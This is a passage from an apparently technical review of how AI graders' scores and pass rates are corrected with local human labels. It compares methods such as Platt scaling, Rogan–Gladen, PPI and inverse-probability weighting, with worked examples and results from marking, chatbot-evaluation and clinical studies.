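The accuracy gap, which is the difference between the share of correct answers on the old task and on the new one, was only weakly correlated with how well a borrowed correction worked. In the primary transfers, its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero. With the second model's answers, the correlation was 0.09.

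The gap in average scores between tasks is a weak guide to a grader's accuracy, because the averages can match even when individual scores are far off. A large gap is also harmless if the scores fall along with the share of correct answers.

Measuring the gap also takes labels from the new task. The uncorrected Brier score on 16 such labels was a better predictor of the error after correction, but a site with 16 labels can use them to fit a correction directly. Afrin and Shihab also devised a test that rejects a borrowed correction only when the evidence of harm is very strong. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, it rejected 13% of the bad corrections.

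### How better probabilities can lead to worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also tried a rule that accepts an answer if the grader's confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise holds it back, with a penalty of 0.5. With Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

A borrowed correction can improve the Brier score but lead to worse decisions. Suppose a grader gives 100 answers a score of 0.95, and 60 of them are right. The correction lowers the score to 0.45, which is closer to the truth, and the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.26. But the decision rule, which had accepted every answer, now holds them all back. If each wrong answer accepted counts as a loss of 1 and each answer held back as a loss of 0.5, the average loss rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

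The Brier score improves when scores move closer to the truth anywhere on the scale, but a decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold. In the example, a correction to 0.60 would have fixed the probability without changing the decisions. A correction that is only partly right can therefore make decisions worse if it moves many scores across the threshold.

### Does a correct average show that a grader is useful?

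Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared AI grades with ratings from people who said they had experience in the relevant job. These workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The test covered 4,501 ratings and 33 grader set-ups, which combined models from six families with various prompts and training methods.

The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the AI graders accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of the same responses. A grader's ranking accuracy was a poor guide to how closely its acceptance rate would match the workers'. Claude Opus 4.7 and a specially trained version of Qwen each ranked about 60% of response pairs in the same order as the workers, but Claude accepted 3% of responses and Qwen about 90%.

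Recalibration with worker ratings removed almost all the average error. For every grader that covered nearly all the responses, the corrected mean was within 0.003 points of the workers' mean. But even the best of these graders explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Its typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 from giving every response the average rating.

Correcting the mean rating also left the acceptance rate off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. The workers' average was 6.97, just below the acceptance threshold of 7, and the corrected scores varied much less than the workers' ratings. Small errors therefore put many responses on the wrong side of the threshold. When Lyu and Thompson instead recalibrated each response's probability of being acceptable, the error in the acceptance rate fell to 0.1 points or less.

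A correct average after recalibration is no evidence that the grader can tell good responses from bad ones, because a constant prediction can achieve the same average. If 61% of the labelled responses are acceptable, giving every response a 61% chance of being acceptable produces the right overall rate without using the grader. To show that it can distinguish good responses from bad ones, the corrected grader has to predict individual ratings better than the constant does.

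All 33 graders ranked pairs better than chance, but a simple model based on the words in each response did almost as well as the best grader (64% against 66%). Each response had only one rating, so part of the remaining error may come from differences between workers.

### Do AI marks agree with teachers' marks?

Researchers often measure agreement between markers with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 20-mark difference counts four times as much as a 10-mark one. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives 0.70 as the usual minimum for automated scoring and 0.80 as strong agreement.

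In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used three AI models to mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The table shows the QWK between each model's marks and the human marks on the 608 assignments they kept for testing.

| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
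| Nottingham | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. Averaging the models' marks gave about the same QWK as the best single model at each university, because the models tended to make the same errors. Agreement between two AI markers is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right.

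The average error was 8.3 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Differences in the mix of strong and weak work explained only an eighth of that gap. The rest remained when Corsi and colleagues compared assignments in the same grade band, so adjusting for the mix of grades would not have removed it. They could not tell how much of it came from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

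Other studies found much better agreement. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used two computer science exams, each marked twice by humans. The table compares each model's average distance from the mean human mark with the average difference between the two human marks.

| Exam | Two human markers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 marks) | 2.61 | 1.86 | 2.43 |
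| Machine learning (about 65 marks) | 5.13 | 3.40 | 3.54 |

This comparison favours the AI models, because averaging two human marks cancels some of their errors. In a fairer test on the computer vision exam, Gemini was still better than a human marker and GPT-5.5 was about as good. These two models therefore stayed accurate across courses. By contrast, among 17 open models, accuracy on one exam was unrelated to accuracy on the other.

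AI graders can also work in small languages. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human marks on 1,545 trial exam essays in Estonian, which has about 900,000 native speakers. When the prompt included the official marking criteria, AI scores were about as accurate as human ones and usually fell within the range of human scores. Results for some other languages are worse. In a study in the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), kappa between AI and human judgments averaged 0.49 for choosing the better of two answers but 0.31 for marking answers directly. Agreement was especially low for Bengali and Odia.

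A model can also grade too generously on one exam and too harshly on another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 models on 977 Portuguese essays and most of those models on 1,400 English essays. Llama 3.3 marked the Portuguese essays too generously by 3% of the scale and the English essays too harshly by 19%. A correction based on either exam would have made the model's grades on the other less accurate. The difference in language may not be the cause, because the two exams also had different questions and marking criteria.

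### What can local labels fix?

All three models in the British study marked too low on average. Corsi and colleagues used 153 locally marked assignments to estimate a fixed number of marks to add for each model. Adding 3.9 marks to Claude's scores reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks and raised its QWK across the three universities from 0.39 to 0.46.

The AI marks were also too close together. The AI gave about 12 marks too many to work that human markers gave less than 50, and about 12 too few to work they gave 70 or more. Some of this is a statistical effect, because a very high mark is often partly luck, and a second marker would tend to give a lower one. Sunkavalli allowed for this by using essays with two human marks. The AI marks were still too close together on two of four English essay sets, but not on the third, and they were too far apart on the fourth.

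Stretching the marks does not solve the problem. When Corsi and colleagues gave Claude's marks the same spread as the human marks, QWK rose to 0.49 but the average error rose to 7.6 marks, slightly worse than with no correction. AI marks contain errors, and stretching the marks enlarges the errors too. The slope that minimises squared error is

slope = correlation with human marks × (spread of human marks / spread of AI marks)

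At Manchester Metropolitan, the averaged AI marks had a correlation of about 0.39 with human marks and needed stretching by a factor of 1.91 to match their spread. Multiplying these two figures gives the best slope for predicting human marks, about 0.75. Because this slope is below 1, the university would have predicted human marks most accurately by moving the AI marks closer together, just as MOS shrinks an unreliable temperature forecast towards normal.

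A fixed adjustment needs very few labels. Sunkavalli corrected each model's average mark on the Portuguese essays, which have a scale of 0 to 1,000. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 labelled essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. This matches a simple formula. If s is the error that would remain after a perfect adjustment, the expected error with n labels is

s × √(1 + 1/n)

With s equal to 160, the formula gives errors of 168, 163 and 161 points. More labels hardly help after the first 30, because nearly all the remaining error varies from essay to essay. Fitting a straight line to 100 essays lowered the error only slightly further, to 154 points.

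The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an adjustment based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The adjustment cut total errors by more than half, but about a quarter of students would still have received the wrong result.

A single adjustment may also be wrong for parts of the same course. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), which covers 3,041 answers in a software course, DeepSeek's marks were 0.55 points too low on average. They were 1.16 points too low on software architecture but 0.32 too high on Spring Boot, a programming framework. Adding 0.55 points to every mark would leave the architecture marks 0.61 too low on average and make the Spring Boot marks 0.87 too high. A course with enough labels could fit an adjustment for each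 topic and partially pool them.

Teachers can also put local information into the prompt, but this has been less reliable. When Corsi and colleagues told the models how common each grade was, the average error fell by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks helped none of them. Maia Polo and colleagues found that showing graders a few human-labelled examples worked less well than using labels to fit a correction.

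Training the grader itself can help more when a site has thousands of labels. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked examples from their two exams. All five were worse than a human marker before training and at least as good afterwards. Training on one exam also improved the models' marking of the other.

### How do graders differ from risk classifiers?

AI graders often fail in the same way as sepsis models. Their scores can rank cases usefully but be too high or too low at a new site, and a threshold chosen at one site may not suit another. A few local labels can then correct the average score but not the ranking.

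Anyone can change an AI grader by editing its prompt. Habibullah and colleagues added a short instruction telling models to mark harshly and never give partial credit for code that did not run. On the computer vision exam, 14 of 17 open models became very inaccurate, and three of these gave almost every student zero. On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made ten models worse but improved seven, mostly because it offset overly generous marking.

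A model's marks can also change with what came earlier in the session. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' marks with human marks on 180 reports from a graduate course. The models' marks drifted away from the human ones as the session history built up. A correction therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and grading procedure. Marking each submission in a new session would keep the history from affecting the marks.

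AI graders also move between tasks that have less in common than two hospitals do. Two hospitals treat many similar patients, so old cases can provide some information about the new site. Maths problems and summaries may have no similar cases at all, which is why importance weighting had no relevant old cases to give more weight to.

Local labels are usually easier to get for a grader than for a risk score. A hospital where sepsis is rare needs many patients to find a few cases, and must wait to see who becomes ill. A university can choose 30 scripts across the full range of marks and have teachers mark them in a few days. Teachers often disagree, so their marks are less certain than unit test results, but they are enough to show whether a grader is much too harsh or generous.

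## How is an average of AI grades corrected?

A company choosing a chatbot may only want to know what share of its answers are correct, not which ones. An AI grader can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but its pass rate may be far from the true one. Experts might have time to grade 200. The pass rate from their grades is right on average, but its margin of error is about 7 percentage points because the sample is small. Several methods combine the two sets of grades. They all treat the experts' grades as the truth, so errors in those grades carry over into the estimate.

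### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For a grader, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails.

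The grader's raw pass rate includes correct answers that it rightly passes and wrong answers that it lets through:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 60% of a chatbot's answers. The formula gives a corrected share of correct answers of (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. To check this, take 1,000 answers, 500 of them correct. The grader passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

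The error depends on the true rate, so subtracting 10 points from every raw rate would not correct it. The same grader would give a raw rate of 42% to a chatbot that is right 20% of the time, and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time.

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It equals the gap between the grader's pass rates for correct and wrong answers, so it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes both equally often. Here the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. If the true rate rises by 10 points, the raw rate rises by 6, and dividing by J recovers the 10 points.

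Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the raw rate. Suppose the chatbot starts writing in a different style, and the grader's sensitivity falls to 0.8. The true rate is still 50%, but the raw rate drops to 55%. With the old sensitivity, the formula returns 0.25 / 0.60, or 42%. The 5-point drop in the raw rate has become an error of 8 points, and with a J of 0.2 it would have become an error of 25 points. Nobody could detect the problem from the AI grades alone, because a worse chatbot and an unchanged grader could also produce a raw rate of 55%.

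### When are human labels alone better?

The sensitivity and specificity usually come from a small set of human-labelled answers, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the margin of error. Leaving out small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the raw rate on n AI-graded answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The labelled set contains m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones.

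In the example, with 10,000 AI grades and 200 human labels, half of them for correct answers, the corrected average has a margin of error of about 9 points. Using the 200 human labels alone gives a smaller margin of 7 points. Grading more answers with the AI would hardly help, because 97% of the variance comes from the labelled set.

Lee and colleagues work out how good a grader must be for this correction to beat human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and at that level the correction helps only when the true rate is near 50%. At 90%, it helps for true rates between about 17% and 83%.

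They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' responses. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. Whether a grader is good enough therefore also depends on the task.

The correction removed the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the 95% intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

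### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It measures the average gap between human and AI grades on a random labelled sample, then adds that gap to the AI's pass rate on the other answers:

estimate = AI rate on unlabelled answers + (human rate − AI rate on labelled answers)

Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and pass 100 of them (50%), while the grader passes 120 of the same 200 (60%). On the 10,000 unlabelled answers, the grader passes 63%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives a corrected pass rate of 63% + (50% − 60%) = 53%.

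The same formula can be written another way:

estimate = human rate + λ × (AI rate on unlabelled answers − AI rate on labelled answers)

PPI sets λ to 1. The grader's pass rate was 3 points higher on the unlabelled answers than on the labelled ones, so PPI raises the human pass rate by the full 3 points, on the assumption that the labelled sample was harder by chance. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

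In the labelled sample, 75% of the answers the grader passed and 12.5% of those it failed were correct. Changing one grade from fail to pass therefore raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.625, not by 1. PPI++ sets λ slightly lower, at 0.61, to allow for random variation in the unlabelled sample.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction also fits this formula, with λ equal to 1/J. The table compares the methods on the example, with margins of error that assume a true rate of 50%.

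| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 50.0% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 51.8% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 53.0% | ±6.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 55.0% | ±9.1 points |

Rogan–Gladen has the widest margin of error because it uses the labels only to measure the grader's error rates. It does not assume the labelled answers are typical of the rest, so it can't use their human pass rate as evidence about the average.

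This ranking holds generally for pass-or-fail grades. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with large samples and an imperfect grader that does better than chance, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. No standard estimator can have a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best λ. For marks on a longer scale, they find that replacing the single λ with a fitted curve can reduce the variance further.

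Another experiment compared Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots on Chatbot Arena votes, using two AI graders and treating 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a win rate. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Intervals from the raw AI grades were narrow, but in three of the six comparisons they never contained the true win rate.

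However, each labelled sample contained only 41 to 49 votes. The usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from those votes alone, and graders this weak did not narrow it, even with PPI++.

### What happens when the labels are old?

PPI++ is the better choice if the labels come from a random sample of the answers under study. Lee and colleagues point out that the methods depend on different assumptions when a site reuses labels from an earlier batch. Rogan–Gladen requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, while PPI requires this of the average gap between human and AI grades. That gap usually changes with the true rate.

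The table shows two ways old labels can mislead. In every row, the true rate in the new batch is 50%, and the grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 when the site collected the labels.

| Difference between the old labels and the new batch | Raw rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% of the old answers were correct | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity has since fallen to 0.8 | 55% | 42% | 45% |

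The second row shows pure label shift, which Rogan–Gladen handles correctly. PPI makes no adjustment because the grader's two kinds of error happened to cancel in the old batch. In the third row, the grader itself behaves differently and both methods fail, with Rogan–Gladen further off.

Lee and colleagues confirmed Rogan–Gladen's advantage under label shift in simulations. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same with real votes in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, although they were promoting a competing method. They changed the share of positive cases in the labelled set to 30% or 70%, while the share in the test set stayed at about 51%. Their own method was off by 14 points in one direction or the other, but Rogan–Gladen was off by less than 1 point.

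### How many labels can a grader save?

The most that AI grades can save depends on their correlation with human grades, ρ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with pass-or-fail grades and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers the AI grades. In the example above, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth at most 320. A tenfold saving would require a correlation of about 0.95. At the other extreme, the best grader of workplace tasks in Lyu and Thompson's study explained only 8.5% of the variation in human ratings, which would make 200 labels worth about 219.

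The limit is tighter when the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the model it grades answers correctly, as can happen with a newly released model. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 in that case, so the AI grades can at most double the effective number of human labels.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a grader judges about 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The grader might fail 72 correct answers and 72 wrong ones, and pass the other 28 wrong ones. Half of its failing marks would then be mistakes, even though it is right 90% of the time. Here ρ², the squared correlation between the AI grades and the human labels, is about 0.30, so 200 human labels combined with many AI grades give about the same precision as 285 human labels alone.

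A grader that passes everything would also agree with the truth on 900 of these answers, so a grader can have a high agreement rate even when its grades give no information about which answers are wrong.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses, pass-or-fail AI grades could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's stated probabilities helped somewhat, but the reduction still stayed below a factor of two when the model being graded was stronger than the grader. The tested models are now old, but this limit applies to newer ones too because it depends on how the grader compares with the model being graded.

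Savings can be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the grader makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 10. Sites that use cheaper, weaker models can also benefit, because they can use a stronger model as the grader.

### Comparing two models

People often use AI grades to find out which of two models is better. A constant error would cancel out in the comparison, but a grader can make different errors on different models' answers.

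Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which the better of two models gets the lower score. The questions are yes-or-no, and the grader marks an answer right if it matches its own. The grader gets 70% of the questions right, and both models answer all of those correctly and some others too. The first model is right 80% of the time. It agrees with the grader on the 70% they both get right and the 20% they both get wrong, so it scores 90%. The second model is right 90% of the time. It agrees with the grader on the same 70% but on only 10% that they both get wrong, so it scores 80%.

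A correction should fix this, but labelling answers from every model is expensive. One possible shortcut is to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and use them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for every model. Fiedler tested this in simulations where the second model was truly 5 points better. The grader's J was 0.3 on the first model's answers, and Fiedler gradually raised it on the second's. By the time J on the second model's answers reached 0.6, the shared correction gave a result further from the truth than the raw grades did.

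Correcting two models' grades with the grader's error rates on only one of them can distort the gap between the models. Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity on its answers are both 0.65. The second model is right 75% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity on its answers are both 0.80. The grader would mark 56% of the first model's answers and 65% of the second's as correct. Correcting both rates with the sensitivity and specificity for the first model gives 70% and 100%, which inflates the true gap of 5 points to 30.

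In the simulations, PPI++ with labels from each model did much better. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time as Fiedler varied the grader's quality.

The shortcut can also reverse the order of two real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Two AI graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether that reasoning led to the right answer. The labels came from a random third of the 717 questions.

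Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points. The table shows the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means Qwen appeared better.

| Method | Source of labels | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
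| Rogan–Gladen | Each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | Each model, same total as Qwen only | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw grades already wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemma, and the shared correction made Qwen's apparent lead about two to three times as large. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction used Qwen's 99% for both models, so it attributed Gemma's low pass rate to wrong answers. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

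PPI++ was the only method to get the order right with both graders, but its estimate of the gap was about three times too large. One of its two intervals just missed the true value, and doubling the number of labels did not fix the problem. When a grader is weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so part of the error may come from which questions happened to fall in the labelled third.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model's answers, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a comparison. Both would have been warning signs in biology, where J for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, which was not clearly better than chance.

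The check can miss smaller problems. In maths, the two models were almost equally accurate, and neither grader's J differed clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points with one grader and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A difference in J too small to detect can therefore make one model wrongly appear better when two are close. Measuring J for each model also requires labels from each, which removes much of the shortcut's saving.

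### Testing a correction on each new system

A site can test directly whether a correction still works for a new system, which might be a different model or the same model with a new prompt. Landesberg and Narayan first fit a rising curve that converts a cheap grader's scores into trusted scores. The curve can also take the length of the answer into account. For each new system, they then collect a few trusted scores and calculate

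residual = trusted score − corrected score

If the average residual is close to zero, the site keeps the correction. If not, it should refit the correction with labels from the new system or stop reporting that system's average. It could also add the average residual to the corrected average, which is the adjustment PPI makes, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer refitting.

An experiment with this method used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap grader and a correction fitted to answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Three other systems passed the test: the same model run again, the same model with a different prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A fourth, which gave deliberately unhelpful answers, failed. Its average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that its corrected scores were much too high.

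Before correction, intervals based on the AI scores never contained the true average. Afterwards, 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time, excluding the unhelpful system. The correction improved ranking less, raising the share of system pairs in the right order from 91% to 94%.

A correction can fail on a system's answers even when the questions stay the same. In a test on computer code, GPT-4o mini graded its own programs, and its scores were still too high after correction, with an average residual of −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a model's preference for its own work.

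The suggested sample for the test is 50 to 200 trusted scores per system. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels will usually detect an average error of 0.08, and one with 200 labels an average error of 0.04. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence when two systems differ by only 0.02. An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as scores that are too high for long answers and too low for short ones.

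The site can't replace these trusted scores with more AI grades. If a grader favors longer answers, for instance, its choices don't show whether the longer answers are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that the grader's comparisons contain no information about how much of such a preference is bias. The site can use a few trusted labels to test an assumption about how much is bias.

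In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the trusted scores came from GPT-5, not people. So the experiment shows that a cheap AI grader can predict an expensive one's scores, but not that the corrected scores match human judgment.

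## What if the local ground truth is flawed?

A correction copies the errors in the labels used to fit it. If a hospital's records miss a third of sepsis cases at every level of risk, a correction fitted to them will make every patient's stated risk a third too low. Adding more labels of the same kind will make the correction more precise but won't remove this error. Weather services have a mild form of this problem when they correct forecasts towards a gridded analysis that has its own errors.

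Local ground truth has four larger faults at sites that use AI scores and grades. People mislabel cases, many cases never get a label, the record may measure something other than the outcome of interest, and a prediction can change the outcome it predicts.

### When people mislabel cases

Human markers often disagree. On the computer vision exam described earlier, two markers differed by an average of 2.6 marks out of 35. If markers are too generous as often as they are too harsh, their errors mostly cancel when a site fits an adjustment to many scripts. But if every marker is 3 marks too harsh, the corrected marks will also be 3 marks too low.

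Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels do not cancel in the same way. When most answers are correct, experts have many more chances to fail a correct answer than to pass a wrong one. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that these mistakes distort a human pass rate just as an AI grader's mistakes distort its pass rate.

Suppose experts pass 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, the experts will pass 78% of all its answers. If only 30% are correct, they will pass 35.5%. These errors also distort individual scores. A recalibration fitted to the experts' labels would give a score of 94% to an answer with a 99% chance of being correct, and 12% to an answer with a 2% chance.

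A site that knows its experts' error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the experts instead of an AI grader. In the first case, (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) gives the true value of 80%.

Expert mistakes also distort the measured accuracy of an AI grader. The grader from the previous section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If half the answers in a batch are correct, and the experts and the grader make their mistakes independently, comparing the grader with the experts' labels gives a measured sensitivity of 84% and a measured specificity of 67%. Correcting the grader's pass rate with these figures gives 52.5%, the experts' own pass rate, instead of the true 50%.

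The error can grow when the true rate changes. In a later batch with 80% correct answers, the grader passes 78%, and the same correction gives an estimate of 88%. Rogan–Gladen should stay accurate when the true rate changes, but mistakes in the labels prevent this.

Choi and colleagues show that a site can recover the grader's real sensitivity and specificity if it knows the human error rates, again provided that the humans and the grader make independent mistakes. If both accept the same fluent but wrong answers, the grader can look better than it is. The researchers derived this method but did not test it, because their experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers.

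To learn its experts' error rates, a site needs some answers settled by a more careful process, such as a panel that resolves disagreements. Even when the error rates are known exactly, correcting for them increases the sampling variance, so with the experts above, the site would need roughly 38% more labels for the same precision. If the site has one label per answer and doesn't know the error rates, it cannot recover the true rate without further assumptions.

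Mislabelling matters most when cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and hospital coders record it for 18 of them but also for 1% of the 980 healthy patients. The records then show about 28 cases, more than a third of them wrong. A panel can find such mistakes, but it cannot settle a dispute over what counts as a case, like the one over sepsis, so the hospital has to choose a definition before it fits a correction.

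### When only some cases have labels

A court can learn whether a defendant would reoffend only by releasing them. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. Similarly, a platform may review only posts that someone flags, and a university may re-mark only scripts whose authors appeal. Researchers call labels collected this way selective labels.

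Suppose a platform's moderators review every post that its filter scores highly, but review low-scoring posts only if users report them.

| Filter's score | Posts | Posts that break the rules | Posts reviewed | Reviewed posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 60% |
| Low | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 50% |

Users mostly report bad posts, so the low-scoring posts that get reviewed break the rules far more often than other low-scoring posts. A correction fitted to the reviewed posts would give low-scoring posts a 50% chance of breaking the rules, when the true figure is 5%. If moderators reviewed only high-scoring posts, the platform would have no labels for low scores, and the correction for those scores would be a guess.

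A random audit fixes this. The platform picks 5% of the 7,600 unreported low-scoring posts at random, which gives 380 posts, and moderators find that about 10 of them break the rules. Each audited post then counts as 20 posts, because it had a 1 in 20 chance of selection. This is an inverse-probability weight:

weight = 1 / probability that the case gets a label

Moderators always review the reported posts, so those posts have a weight of 1. The estimate for low-scoring posts is (200 + 20 × 10) / (400 + 20 × 380), or 5%. Its margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, because the estimate depends heavily on those 10 posts.

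Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, used a perfectly calibrated model to simulate several kinds of selection in which cases have labels. The model's true sensitivity was 0.75, but it appeared to be 0.63 when hard cases were more likely to have labels and 0.85 when easy cases were. When positive cases were twice as likely as negative ones to have labels, the apparent sensitivity stayed at 0.75 but the model looked miscalibrated. This kind of selection doubles the apparent odds at every score, so a true risk of 50% looks like 67%. Weighting recovered the true results when the researchers used the correct selection probabilities.

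They also simulated the use of three models on real hospital data. The models predicted the results of blood tests so that doctors could skip tests with predictable results. The skipped tests left no labels, so the remaining labels came from the hardest cases. The AUROC measured on those cases was up to 20% lower than the true one, so a hospital might have withdrawn a tool that worked well.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of alerts at random and giving the resulting labels more weight. In the simulation, this recovered the true AUROC. Estimating how often doctors ignore alerts would be less reliable, because their reasons may not appear in the records.

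Selective labels can even reverse a model's ranking. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal heart traces (ECGs), and 100 of them have a heart problem that the trace can't show. Doctors order an invasive test for 90 of these 100, because of their symptoms, and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of the tested patients are ill, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients, with only their traces as input, will treat a normal trace as a danger sign.

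Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found evidence of this in emergency department records. They trained three ECG models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass, using patients who had the invasive test. Among tested patients, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48 for major heart events in the next 30 days. The outcomes differ, so the two ranges are not directly comparable, but a value below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. Recalibration can't reverse a ranking, and the error wouldn't show up in labels from tested patients.

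### When random audits are not possible

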